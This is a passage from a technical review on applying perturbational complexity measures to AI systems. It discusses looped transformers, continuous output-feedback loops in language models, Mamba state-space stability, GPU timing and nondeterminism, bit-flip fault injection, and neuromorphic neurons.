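| Agent | Raw PCI-A |
|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
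| Gated recurrent | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Workspace | 0.33 ± 0.02 |

The workspace agent scored less than half as much as either baseline, though it should have scored highest if tighter coupling between parts always raised complexity. Phua suggests that a shared workspace makes activity more redundant and pulls the agent back towards a few habitual patterns after a disturbance. The baselines may also have scored highly because the pulse disorganised their behaviour. Phua treats the result as a warning against applying raw compressibility to engineered agents as if they were cortex, not as evidence against PCI in people.

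The feedforward agent has the highest score in the table, which suggests a more basic problem. This agent computes its activity afresh from each observation. If the pulse had not changed later observations, the agent's response would have lasted exactly one step, and the difference from an unpulsed run would have been zero for the rest of the episode. Such a record is extremely easy to compress, so the high score can't reflect a response that unfolded inside the agent over many steps.

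Phua let both the observations and the actions vary. All evaluations were "autonomous rollouts", meaning that the trained agent chose its own actions without help from the program it had imitated. The agent's dynamics were not autonomous in the dynamical-systems sense, because it received a new observation at every step that depended on what it had just done. A pulse could change an action, the action could move the agent to another square, and the new view could then change the agent's activity.

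Phua doesn't describe a matched run without the pulse. The method compresses the states themselves, so it also counts activity that would have occurred without the pulse. An agent without memory will produce a varied record whenever its view keeps changing. Phua also doesn't specify which activity was pulsed and recorded in the two agents that have no workspace, so the three scores may not come from comparable recordings.

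The workspace agent may have scored low because noise stayed unchanged in its slots, rather than because of redundancy or habitual patterns. According to Phua, the four slots rarely fill up in such short episodes. A slot that nothing overwrites behaves like a unit with a self-connection of 1, so a pulse of noise would stay there at full strength. The response would last, but as long runs of identical digits, which compress to almost nothing. The low score doesn't show that the agent was insensitive to disturbance. In a separate test, noise at about 4% of the normal size of workspace activity cut its accuracy when reporting the cues from 100% to 75%.

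It would address most of these problems to replay one episode's observations to pulsed and unpulsed copies, then compress the difference between the two copies. The feedforward agent should respond for exactly one step, which checks the code. A second pair of runs with live observations would then show how much the gridworld adds to the response.

### Looped transformers

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, apply the same block of layers repeatedly before producing a token. Part of their depth is therefore a series of recurrent steps that share one update rule, whereas the rule in an ordinary transformer changes from layer to layer, which makes its depth non-autonomous.

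Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, is the most studied example. It runs two layers once, then a block of four layers many times, then two final layers. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) writes the repeated part as

z(r + 1) = F(z(r); x),

where x is the text and z(r) holds the hidden states, keys and values after r loops. Huginn feeds the embedded text into the block again on every loop. For a fixed text, this is a constant input, and the dynamics are autonomous.

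In a pulse experiment on Huginn, both runs must use the same starting state z(0), which is otherwise random. The state should also be recorded once per loop, always after the same layer. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that each layer in the block tends to settle at its own fixed point. Recordings taken after every layer would therefore keep cycling through these points even when the state had stopped changing from one loop to the next.

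Blayney and colleagues followed four models for 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a converted version of Llama settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. Ouro receives the text only as its starting state. If the later states of such a model did not depend at all on its starting state, they would contain no information about the text.

The linear example helps explain why repeated input makes looped models more stable. Without repeated input, the linear part of the update copies the old state forward in full, like a self-connection of 1, whereas a model with repeated input mixes in the text and keeps only part of the old state. Blayney and colleagues measured the largest multiplier for this linear part in three converted models and found values between 0.45 and 0.52. At 0.5, only 0.1% of a pulse would remain after ten loops, but the real response also passes through the non-linear layers.

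*Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026) measured the whole response by adding random noise equal to 10% of the state's length partway through the computation and tracking the size of the difference from the run without noise. In Huginn, the difference shrank by a factor of 0.892 per loop, much like the unit with a self-connection of 0.9, so 32% remained after ten loops. In Sona, a smaller recurrent model that applies its blocks eight times, the difference grew by 5–7% per application. Reusing the same layers therefore doesn't guarantee that a response will fade.

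Dau and colleagues also tested two ordinary transformers and report that the difference grew by 1.1% per layer in one and 6% per layer in the other, Qwen3-1.7B. They also report that it grew more than 80-fold over 28 layers in Qwen3, but 6% per layer would give only about a fivefold increase, so the 80-fold figure needs checking. They could not establish why Huginn contracts. Training Sona with varying numbers of loops, as Huginn's developers had done, barely changed its response.

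#### Settled, circling and drifting states

The effect of a pulse may depend on whether the state has settled when the pulse arrives. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* counts a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per loop for the rest of the recording. Tokens converge after different numbers of loops, and later tokens can converge before earlier ones. Changes below this threshold can still add up to a steady drift, so the total distance travelled is also worth checking.

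*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, shows that the model's states converge for many tokens but keep orbiting or drifting in one direction for others, especially where the text involves arithmetic or deliberation. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states, so Huginn's general pattern of movement is robust even to replacing the whole starting state, which is in effect a very strong pulse.

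A pulse can shift a state forwards or backwards along its orbit. The pulsed run then follows the same path as the unpulsed one but stays out of step with it, so the difference between them never disappears. Measuring the distance from the pulsed state to the nearest point on the unpulsed orbit would distinguish a shift in timing from a change of path. In either case, PCI-ST would keep rising with the length of the recording. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether such orbits contribute to the model's reasoning or are just a slow part of settling.

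#### Which loop should receive the pulse?

Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, injected vectors for 50 concepts into Ouro and asked it whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. They ran the model with one to eight loops and tried an injection in every loop. Ouro detected injections more often when they were close to the final loop, and it named the concept more accurately only when the injection was in the final loop.

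Hahami and colleagues found almost the reverse in ordinary Llama, which could locate only early injections. However, the tasks differ, and an injection in Ouro's last loop has a short route to the output. Chen and colleagues measured only Ouro's reports, so the effect of an early injection may have faded or survived in a form that later loops did not turn into words. Subtracting the states of a matched, uninjected run after each loop would distinguish these possibilities.

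### Feeding a language model its own averaged output

An ordinary transformer can also become a recurrent system if its output returns as a continuous vector instead of a chosen token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, gave a model a fixed prompt followed by a single input vector x. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Jones then averaged the embeddings of all the tokens, weighted by those probabilities, and put the result back in place of x:

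next x = Σ pₜ eₜ, with p = softmax(z(x)/T).

Here eₜ is the embedding of token t, z(x) is the vector of logits, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. Each new vector replaces the last one, so the text never gets longer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the state is therefore 896 numbers, and the same rule updates it at every step. Any change in the probabilities feeds into the next step, even if the most likely token stays the same. These results do not carry over directly to ordinary generation, where the text grows and the tokens are discrete.

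The derivative of this rule shows what happens to a very small pulse in one step. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, it is

(1/T) × C × J,

where J describes how far the network's final hidden state moves when x moves, and C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities. C is large when several tokens with very different embeddings compete, because a small shift in probability then moves the average a long way.

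Jones proved that at a high enough temperature the loop contracts to a single fixed point from any starting state. At very low temperatures, one token usually takes nearly all the probability, C almost vanishes, and the loop behaves like greedy decoding and eventually repeats itself. Chaos appears between these extremes, and in four long temperature sweeps it occurred between about 0.6 and 1.9, interleaved with temperatures at which the loop repeated. Eleven of the fourteen standard models Jones swept this way became chaotic at some temperature. Steering the model by adding a fixed vector to its residual stream widened the chaotic regions.

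To measure the Lyapunov exponent, Jones ran a second copy of the loop from a state 0.000001 away and reset the gap to that size after every step. This amounts to giving the loop a new tiny pulse at each step. In the chaotic parts of one map of temperatures and steering strengths, the median exponent was 0.30. At that rate, a small difference doubles about every 2.3 steps and grows a millionfold in about 46. In one loop that repeated every eight steps, a small difference shrank to 1.1% of its size with each repeat.

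A strong pulse can have a permanent effect even when the effects of weaker ones fade. At one setting, the loop produced "The existence" paragraph after paragraph from one starting state and "is it is it" from another. Both patterns were stable, so a pulse large enough to push the state from one to the other would leave a difference that never fades. Testing several pulse strengths would reveal such a switch as a sudden jump in how long the response lasts.

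In a short recording, a long settling period can also look like chaos. Jones usually discarded the first 300 steps and measured the next 300, then ran samples of the apparently chaotic loops for 100,000 steps. In one map, 16 of 192 loops eventually began to repeat, and in another, 49 of 192 did. Some took more than 90,000 steps.

Rounding errors act as unplanned pulses in these loops. Jones ran the same loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the chip grouped them into batches. The text differed between runs in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. When the batches had the same shape, the two runs matched exactly. In 16-bit arithmetic, even the repeating loops diverged between runs within a step or two, so a pulse experiment on this kind of loop needs 64-bit numbers and identical batches.

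## Using state-space steps as time

A state-space layer's update is linear in its state, so a researcher can often calculate the response to a pulse without delivering the pulse.

### The impulse response of a fixed layer

In earlier state-space models such as S4, the matrices that carry the state forward (A), bring in the input (B) and read out the output (C) are the same at every step, which makes the layer time-invariant. If the input is 1 at one step and 0 at all others, the output k steps later is

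K(k) = C Aᵏ B.

Engineers call this sequence the impulse response. The output for any other input is a sum of impulse responses, one for each step, scaled by the input at that step. This sum is a convolution with kernel K. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) explains that this convolution lets S4 compute its output directly from its input. The kernel describes how one brief input changes all later outputs, so it is the closest formal match to an evoked response.

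The match is limited because ongoing activity in a time-invariant layer cancels when we subtract the unpulsed run, so the response is the same whatever the layer was doing. The kernel describes the wiring but can't show a change of state, such as the one between wakefulness and sleep that PCI detects.

A kernel can also peak late without any activity building up. Suppose one number in the state keeps 90% of its value at each step, another keeps 50%, and the output is the first minus the second. After a pulse of 1 to both, the output is 0 at first, 0.40 after one step, 0.60 after three and 0.35 after ten. Both numbers shrank at every step, so a researcher should record the state as well as the output.

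### A step size that depends on the text

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, describe Mamba's update for a single number in the state, which they call a cell. Each cell has a fixed decay rate λ. At every token the layer computes a step size Δ, and the cell becomes a weighted average of its old value and a new value c that depends on the token:

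h(t) = e^(−λΔ(t)) h(t − 1) + (1 − e^(−λΔ(t))) c(t).

According to *MambaByte* (2024), the cell keeps its old value regardless of the token as Δ approaches 0, and replaces it with the new value as Δ becomes very large.

Now add a pulse to the cell and let both runs read the same text with the same step sizes. The new values cancel when we subtract the runs, and the share of the pulse that remains is

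exp(−λ × sum of Δ since the pulse).

In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026) note that Mamba's update can be read as sampling a continuous process, with Δ as the interval between samples. A protocol can therefore measure time by counting tokens or by summing Δ to get the accumulated internal time. The table shows one pulse on both time scales for a cell with λ = 1.

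| Accumulated Δ | Share remaining | Tokens if Δ = 0.1 | Tokens if Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 5 | 50 |
| 1 | 37% | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 14% | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 5% | 30 | 300 |

The response falls to 5% at an internal time of about 3 in both cases, which takes about 30 tokens when Δ is 0.1 and 300 when Δ is 0.01. Humphries and Midgley state that Mamba initialises its step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. At the bottom of that range, the same decay would take about 3,000 tokens.

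Step size varies within real texts. If Δ is 0.1 for ten tokens and 0.01 after that, the response falls to 37% in ten tokens and then takes another 200 to reach 5%. This is a single exponential decay in internal time, but a plot against tokens seems to show a fast phase and a slow phase, which could suggest two mechanisms.

A pulse to the layer's input has a different effect from a pulse to its state, because Δ also controls how much of the input enters the cell. If the pulse changes c by 1 at one token, the cell changes by 0.095 when Δ is 0.1 and by 0.010 when Δ is 0.01. The response at the smaller Δ starts about ten times weaker but lasts ten times longer, so over a long text both responses add up to the same total. A fixed significance threshold could still detect the stronger response and miss the weaker one.

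### Why internal time can't be the only axis

Internal time has a clear advantage because each cell decays at a constant rate along it. But internal time differs between channels in the same layer. In the small Mamba models that Humphries and Midgley trained, each block has 128 channels with 16 cells each, and every channel has its own Δ. At the same token, internal time could be 3 in one channel and 0.3 in another. All rows of a response matrix must share the same timestamps, so the columns have to be tokens. The researcher can save Δ for every channel and use it to interpret each row.

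Cells in the same channel share the same Δ but decay at different rates, λ. In one of the trained models, λ ranged from 0.91 to 17.1. At Δ = 0.1, the slowest of these cells would take 33 tokens to decay to 5% of its initial value, and the fastest would take two. The unit of internal time is also arbitrary, since doubling λ and halving Δ leaves the decay unchanged. Comparisons between cells or models should therefore use λ times the accumulated Δ.

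A pulse to a cell can also change the step sizes in the layers above, because they depend partly on the output of the cell's layer. It doesn't change the step sizes in the cell's own layer, which that layer computes from its input. Taking Δ from the unpulsed run gives both runs the same time scale.

Mamba's cells also can't excite one another within a layer, because A is diagonal, so each cell's update uses its own previous value and no other cell's. A pulse can persist in a cell for thousands of tokens, but it can't travel to a second cell and back, as it can between two connected units in a recurrent network. Cells can interact only through the layers above or, in free generation, through the text.

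Mamba-3 partly changes this because its state consists of pairs of numbers that rotate as they decay, so a difference in one number moves into the other and back. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) shows oscillations at several timescales in a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. Long-context prediction relied heavily on the rotation, and removing it increased the size of the state at 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. A recording of one number in a pair could cross zero repeatedly while the pair as a whole only shrank, and PCI-ST, which counts transitions, could score that rotation as complexity.

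### Freezing time

A selective model can preserve information by keeping Δ close to 0 for a long stretch of text. Horbatko calls this "freeze time", a term from earlier work. At Δ = 0, the cell holds its state exactly and takes in no new input. If Δ is 0.0001 for 500 tokens and λ is 1, a pulse loses only about 5% of its size. The response is then a plateau that spans 500 columns on the token axis but only 0.05 units on the internal axis.

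Freezing fails when the model can't keep Δ small for long enough. This can happen when the tokens it should ignore look much like the ones it should store. In Horbatko's formal version, the average Δ over every relevant stretch is at least some positive number m. The share of the response remaining after ℓ tokens is then at most e^(−λmℓ). With λ = 1 and m = 0.01, any response in that cell falls to 5% or less within about 300 tokens.

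The text after a pulse can therefore determine how long the response lasts. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that repeated or periodic input shifts Δ and speeds up forgetting, so a repetitive continuation could shorten a response. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found short phrases that irreversibly overwrite information in the hidden state. The response to a pulse followed by such a phrase might look brief even in a model that usually remembers well.

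*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) describes an attempt to reconstruct the input from Mamba's hidden states. Much more information was lost for mathematical tokens, names of organisations and non-standard dialects of English than for other material. So a pulse that resembles one kind of token may not show how long the model retains another.

Rounding can stop a pulse from fading. With λ = 1 and Δ = 0.001, a cell should keep 99.9% of its state at each token. But the 16-bit format bfloat16 has no number between about 0.996 and 1, so 0.999 rounds up to 1 and the cell keeps all of its state. Humphries and Midgley point out that this would happen to the slowest cells in one of their models.

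### The Mamba stability theorem

Halloran and colleagues proved that small differences do not grow exponentially inside a Mamba layer. The proof takes only a few steps. From one token to the next, a small difference in a cell is multiplied by e^(−λΔ). Over many tokens, these factors multiply to exp(−λ × sum of Δ). Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens gives the Lyapunov exponent of the cell:

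exponent = −λ × average Δ.

Mamba's design guarantees that λ is positive and Δ is never negative, so the exponent can't be positive. In the example with λ = 1, the exponent is −0.1 per token when Δ is 0.1 and −0.01 per token when Δ is 0.01. Per unit of internal time, it is −1 in both cases.

The theorem applies to both Mamba and Mamba-2, but it assumes a diagonal A and covers one layer at a time. The proof also differentiates the new state only with respect to the old state, which, as Humphries and Midgley note, holds Δ, B and C at their values in the unpulsed run. This is exact for a pulse to a cell in the layer under study, but it omits the effect on the layers above, where the pulse changes the input and therefore Δ, B and C.

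Two more recent results allow the step sizes to change. *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* bounds the difference between two runs, with a bound that grows linearly with the length of the text. Humphries and Midgley prove a bound that doesn't grow with length, provided that the step sizes in the two runs stay within a fixed ratio of each other. Suppose the runs start from the same state, Δ differs between them by at most a factor of 1.1 at every token, and c is the same in both and lies between −1 and 1. Then a cell in one run never differs from the same cell in the other by more than 0.2, however long the text.

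They also searched for the most damaging small changes to the inputs of their trained blocks, allowing a change at every position. The largest effect on a block's output grew by a factor of only 1.4 to 7.3 when the input was lengthened from 10 steps to 5,000, and part of that growth came from having more positions to search. These were two-block models trained on one day of share-trading data, so the numbers may not hold for a language model.

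#### Why the theorem doesn't settle free generation

A stack of layers can amplify a difference for a while even if every layer shrinks it. Suppose two cells in successive layers each keep 90% of their state and take 10% from their input, and the first feeds the second. If a pulse raises the first cell's state by 1, the difference in the second cell is 0.10 at once and rises to 0.39 eight tokens later before fading. On a fixed text, this growth is temporary provided that freezing fails in every layer. Under that condition, Horbatko's bound for a deep Mamba model multiplies an exponential decay by a power of the distance, and the decay eventually outweighs the power.

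Other parts of the network can amplify differences too. Humphries and Midgley calculated that the normalisation step at the start of a block could magnify a tiny change up to 3.9 times on the inputs they observed, but about 653 times on an input whose coordinates are all equal. Zubić and Scaramuzza state that their stability criterion for Mamba's core does not guarantee that the full network is stable. In their experiments, training forecasting models to meet the criterion cut violations by about 92% but did not by itself make the forecasts more accurate when they corrupted the input.

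In free generation, a small difference can also change which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities the model picks. The theorem does not limit later differences once the inputs differ by a whole token, so the two texts could diverge completely even if a Mamba layer satisfied the theorem at every step.

Halloran and colleagues tested whole models by switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which introduces small errors throughout. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test changed by an average of 0.10 or 0.48 percentage points in Mamba, depending on the 16-bit format, and by 0.13 or 0.41 in comparable transformers. Mamba was therefore about as stable as the transformers before fine-tuning, but it was more stable afterward. Multiple-choice accuracy is a weak test of free generation, because a model can give the same answer after its internal states have diverged.

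### Influence scores from a single run

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, estimated how much each token influences later outputs in three Mamba models. Their score sums each token's influence on all later outputs using the values of A, B and C from an ordinary run, so it needs no pulse. Influence was concentrated in the middle and late layers, and recent tokens had more influence than early ones. Late tokens have fewer outputs left to influence, so the length of the remaining text can't explain the greater influence of recent tokens. When the input was noisy, influence fell in only one of the three models, a version with 2.8 billion parameters.

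A summed score has no time course, so a strong, brief response and a weak, lasting one can have the same total, as in the example with Δ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01. Recording the influence on each later token separately would distinguish them.

### One hop, a chain or many paths

Horbatko also calculates how quickly influence fades along attention's single hop and Mamba's chain of states, under conditions that make retaining information difficult. If attention is spread thinly over the whole text, the weight on a token near the start falls roughly as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the distance in tokens. In Mamba, influence decays exponentially if freezing fails.

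Sessa, which Horbatko introduced in April 2026, puts attention inside a feedback loop. Each output s combines a new signal f with a weighted average of the layer's own earlier outputs:

s(t) = f(t) + γ(t) × Σ α(t, j) s(j), summed over all j before t.

Here α is an attention weight and γ, which is always between −1 and 1, sets the strength of the feedback. Influence can pass from one token to another directly or through any combination of the tokens in between, so there are 512 possible paths between tokens ten positions apart. Each path may carry very little influence, but the number of paths grows so quickly with distance that the total can fall more slowly than 1/ℓ. The table sets each influence to 100% at a distance of one token for attention and Sessa, and zero tokens for Mamba. It uses an average λΔ of 0.01 and a Sessa exponent of one half.

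| Distance in tokens | Attention, 1/ℓ | Mamba, e^(−0.01ℓ) | Sessa, 1/√ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 32% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 3% |

Mamba would appear to have the most persistent response in a 100-token recording but the least persistent in a 1,000-token recording. The ranking also depends on the assumptions, because attention that focuses sharply on one token can carry that token's influence across any distance, and Mamba can do the same while its time step is near zero.

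Hybrid models contain both attention and state-space layers, so a response that has vanished from the state could return through attention to an earlier token. Attention does not always recover the information, however. Le Mercier and colleagues found that some of their overwriting phrases made performance on a retrieval test collapse in Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid, but not in pure transformers.

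### Computing the steps in parallel

The recurrence seems to require a chip to work through the tokens in order, but linearity allows a shortcut. For a single cell, two successive updates are

h(1) = a₁ h(0) + b₁ and h(2) = a₂ h(1) + b₂.

Substituting the first into the second gives

h(2) = (a₂a₁) h(0) + (a₂b₁ + b₂),

which has the same form as a single update. A chip can therefore merge neighbouring updates in many places at once, then merge the results. This method, a parallel scan, can produce all the states for 1,024 tokens in ten rounds. It works for Mamba even though a and b change with every token, because the layer computes them from its input before the scan begins. A tanh network has no such shortcut, since two tanh updates do not combine into one of the same form.

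Unlike prefill in a transformer, which changes only the order of the work, a scan can also change which values are used to calculate a state. The chip may calculate the state at token 501 from merged blocks of updates without using the stored state at token 500. If a researcher changes that stored value after the scan, the state at token 501 stays the same. When S4 runs as a convolution, it computes its outputs without calculating the states at all.

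State-space steps are therefore moments in the model's equations, but the chip need not compute them one after another. They can still serve as a time axis, because if a researcher adds the pulse to b at token 500 before the scan starts, every later state will match a step-by-step run, apart from rounding. But the response then passes through each state in turn only in the equations. For this to happen in the computation too, the researcher has to run the recurrence one token at a time, as the model does anyway when it generates text.

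## Using wall-clock time and hardware cycles

A network's equations determine the order of its steps but not how long each step takes. A researcher has to measure those durations on the hardware, which gives a trace in seconds, like a brain recording, or in clock cycles.

### What the clock measures

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU runs a series of small programs, called kernels, that each perform an operation such as a matrix multiplication on many numbers at once. The delay between layer 10 and layer 11 in a trace is the time these kernels take, plus any time the chip spends waiting.

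Much of the delay comes from reading memory. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, and its chip can read 2 trillion bytes per second. Reading every parameter takes 8 ms, so the model can generate at most one token every 8 ms for a single text. During prefill, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for many positions, so the same 8 ms of reading covers a whole prompt.

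A very large model runs on several GPUs, which wait for one another's results. On a shared server, other people's requests also affect the timing. *LLM-42* (2026) describes dynamic batching, in which the server processes requests in groups, so the same request may run alongside different ones each time. A token can then take longer even though the request's text is the same.

The tool that delivers the pulse also adds to the measured time. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, built a tool for injecting faults into language models. One model took about 780–840 ms per multiple-choice prompt without the tool and 870–920 ms with it. A researcher who used the tool only in the pulsed run would therefore measure a delay of 80 or 90 ms even if the pulse had zero strength. Running the tool in both conditions, with a zero-strength pulse in the control, removes most of this difference.

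Timestamps can also be wrong because the main program usually sends kernels to the GPU without waiting for them to finish. A timestamp may therefore mark when the program requested an operation instead of when the operation ran. Making the program wait after every layer gives more accurate timestamps but slows the run.

Counting hardware cycles corrects for changes in clock speed. If a chip slows its clock because it is hot, an operation takes more seconds but may need the same number of cycles. Cycle counts still include time spent waiting for memory or other devices.

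### Converting tokens to seconds

During decode, the delay between two positions is the number of tokens between them multiplied by the time per token. The table compares a chip assumed to take 20 ms per token with one assumed to be ten times faster.

| Quantity | 20 ms per token | 2 ms per token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in 300 ms | 15 | 150 |
| Delay of a response 63 positions away | 1.26 s | 126 ms |
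| Length of a 256-token recording | 5.12 s | 0.51 s |

The response that Luick found 63 positions after a pulse would fall well outside PCI's 300 ms window on the slower chip and well inside it on the faster one. A protocol that copied this window from brain research would detect the second peak only on the faster chip, even if the activations were the same on both.

During prefill, the delay almost disappears. The chip computes both positions in parallel within the same layer, so any small gap between them depends on how the kernel divides the work. Luick's experiment used a fixed text, which either mode could process, so the response has a definite lag in tokens but not in seconds.

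Sampling rates used for the brain convert just as poorly to a neural network. Sinitsyn and colleagues sampled the brain every 2.76 ms. At that rate, about seven samples would fall within each token on the slower chip. If the model had 26 layers that took equal time, each layer would last 0.77 ms, and the recording would sample only about one layer in every 3.6. On the faster chip, some tokens would contain no samples.

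### Pausing the machine

Suppose a researcher pauses a run for ten seconds between layers 10 and 11. Layer 11 still receives the same stored numbers and applies the same weights. The update rule has no term for elapsed time, so every later activation is the same as it would have been without the pause. Only the trace changes, because it now includes ten seconds in which nothing happens. Similarly, running the whole chip at half speed doubles every interval in the trace but leaves the activations unchanged.

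However, a complexity index computed along this axis would change. For example, a response might fill a matrix of 100 rows and 106 columns and have a PCI of 0.50. At 362.5 samples per second, a ten-second pause adds 3,625 identical columns. If the algorithm reads the matrix column by column, the pause adds about one new piece but makes the string 35 times longer. If the repeated column has the same share of ones as the rest of the matrix, PCI falls to about 0.02.

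On the scale used for patients, that is a fall from a typical waking score to one far below any unconscious person's, even though the network has computed exactly the same thing. The score therefore can't be measuring a property of the computation alone.

A pause can affect a model's activations if it changes the text the model receives. For example, an agent might read a later time from a clock, or a web search might fail because the agent waited too long. Replaying the same inputs removes this effect.

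### When a change of speed also changes the numbers

A busy server can slow a run and also alter its activations, because processing the run in a larger batch can change the rounding. The delay alone does not affect the activations. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this batch effect from two other sources of variation: changes in hardware or software, and kernels that add numbers in an unpredictable order even when nothing has changed. Such kernels are uncommon in language-model inference.

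*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the batch effect in three models, using batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing only the batch size shifted the activations by a median of about 1% and changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases. By the twentieth token, which takes 0.4 seconds to reach at 20 ms per token, 25% of pairs of runs were on different tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of the 5,610 texts tested per model diverged.

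The shift also had no consistent direction. Activations from batches of 4 and 16 differed by about as much as those from batches of 4 and 8, so each batch size acted like an independent draw of noise. Averaging over batch sizes should reduce this noise as long as the texts still match, much as averaging over trials does in a brain experiment, but keeping the batch size fixed is simpler.

Changing to faster hardware can raise the same problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, for four models on two and four GPUs, instability in token probabilities was roughly 5 to 11 times greater in bfloat16 than in float16, which is also a 16-bit format but keeps more digits. The table of chip speeds above therefore describes an ideal case in which the faster chip reproduces the slower one's arithmetic.

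Special kernels can keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, but they are slower. *CoRun* (2026) reports that four groups of matrix multiplications each took an extra 8.61 to 19.16 ms and attention took an extra 13.97 ms, for a total of between 59 and 80 ms. Using these kernels to make the activations more reproducible may therefore also lengthen the trace by a quarter of PCI's window.

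### What happens inside the chip

Clock time always follows causal order, because a chip can't use a number before it exists. The intervals are equal in seconds, but the chip may compute several layers in one interval and only wait for memory in the next. Whether the other properties of brain time hold depends on what the rows of the response matrix represent.

If each row is a coordinate of a particular layer, timing the activations doesn't change how they affect one another. The rule for computing activations still changes from layer to layer, and for a fixed text, activity still can't return to a layer that has already run.

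If each row is instead a physical circuit, the effects of a pulse can pass through the same row many times, because a GPU uses the same arithmetic circuits for layer 1, then layer 2, and so on. The physical laws that govern these circuits also stay the same throughout. Because the chip reuses its circuits, a hardware recording could show activity returning to its starting point even in a network that has no loops.

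Memory locations are worse as rows because software often reuses them to save space. A location that holds part of layer 10 may hold part of layer 11 a moment later, so its trace would mix two channels.

### Disturbing the hardware itself

Adding a vector to an activation and timing the response is still an experiment on the network. A researcher can also disturb the chip itself, for instance by flipping a bit (changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse). Engineers have studied these errors closely because radiation and failing components cause them naturally.

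Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, distinguish three levels at which researchers inject faults. At the algorithm level, they change a weight or an activation, which may be equivalent to an ordinary pulse. At the instruction level, they flip bits that a GPU instruction is using. At the microarchitecture level, they simulate the chip's registers and other components in detail.

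Even a time course measured in hardware cycles needn't match wall-clock time. The most detailed simulators can run orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU, but if a fault spreads for 1,000 simulated cycles, that count is the same however many real seconds the simulation takes.

Chai and colleagues flipped bits in GPU instructions while six models were running, with 4,000 runs per model and one to eight faults per run. They classified each outcome as masked if the output was unaffected, as silent data corruption if any token changed, and as a detected error if the program stopped or crashed. Abnormal outcomes became more common as the number of faults increased.

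These categories are too coarse to describe an evoked response. A fault can change thousands of activations without changing a token, and this scheme would count it as masked. A crash ends the recording only because the machine has failed, and it has no equivalent when a researcher adds a vector to an activation.

The size of the disturbance is also hard to control. In float16, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to 32,768. Flipping bits at random therefore produces a mix of tiny and enormous disturbances.

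#### A brief fault or a lasting one

Huang and colleagues injected single bit flips into three models on 13 tasks. They flipped bits in activations to represent computation faults, or in weights to represent memory faults. A flipped activation is a pulse because it changes one value once. A flipped weight persists and changes the network's update rule for the rest of the run, so the later differences no longer show how the original network responds to a brief disturbance.

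The models' average accuracy on a programming test was 42.4% without faults. It fell to 40.2% after an activation fault during prefill and to 38.2% after a weight fault. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger fall to the faulty weight's continuing effect. A researcher who treated both faults as pulses could mistake this continuing disturbance for a lasting response to a brief one.

The effect of a fault also depended on the stage of the computation. On a multiple-choice science test, average accuracy was 76.3% without faults, 75.7% after an activation fault during prefill, and 73.4% after one during the computation of the first output token. A fault later in decode barely changed accuracy (76.2%) because the first token had already given the answer. The clock time of a fault would explain little here unless we also knew which token the model was computing.

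Faults did the most damage in the last three or four layers. When Huang and colleagues injected faults into one model on the same test, accuracy was 81.3% to 82.2% for faults in the first 29 layers and 80.2% to 80.4% for faults in the last three. They suggest that later layers partly correct an early fault, while a late fault reaches the output before they can correct it. Hahami and colleagues found that Llama failed to locate late injections, which doesn't conflict with this result because damaging an answer takes less processing than identifying what caused the damage.

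*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) finds where a fault occurred by comparing a damaged model's hidden states and other activations with those of a clean copy. A pulse experiment uses the same comparison, but here the researcher knows the response and wants to find the disturbance.

### Chips that compute with physical time

Neuromorphic chips imitate features of nervous systems, such as neurons that communicate through brief spikes. In some designs, the physical decay of a voltage or another quantity is part of the computation, so a delay changes the result.

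*Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (Ulhaq, 2024) describes an artificial neuron built around a ferroelectric capacitor, which holds an electrical polarisation. Short voltage pulses change the polarisation, which then relaxes, much as a neuron's membrane accumulates input and gradually loses it.

A simple model shows why timing matters. Suppose each input raises a neuron's voltage by 0.6, the neuron fires at 1, and between inputs the voltage decays as

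V(t) = V(0) e^(−t/20), with t in milliseconds.

If two inputs arrive 5 ms apart, 0.47 remains from the first when the second arrives. The total is 1.07, so the neuron fires. If they arrive 50 ms apart, only 0.05 remains, the total is 0.65, and the neuron does not fire. A 45 ms delay between layers of an ordinary transformer would not change its output.

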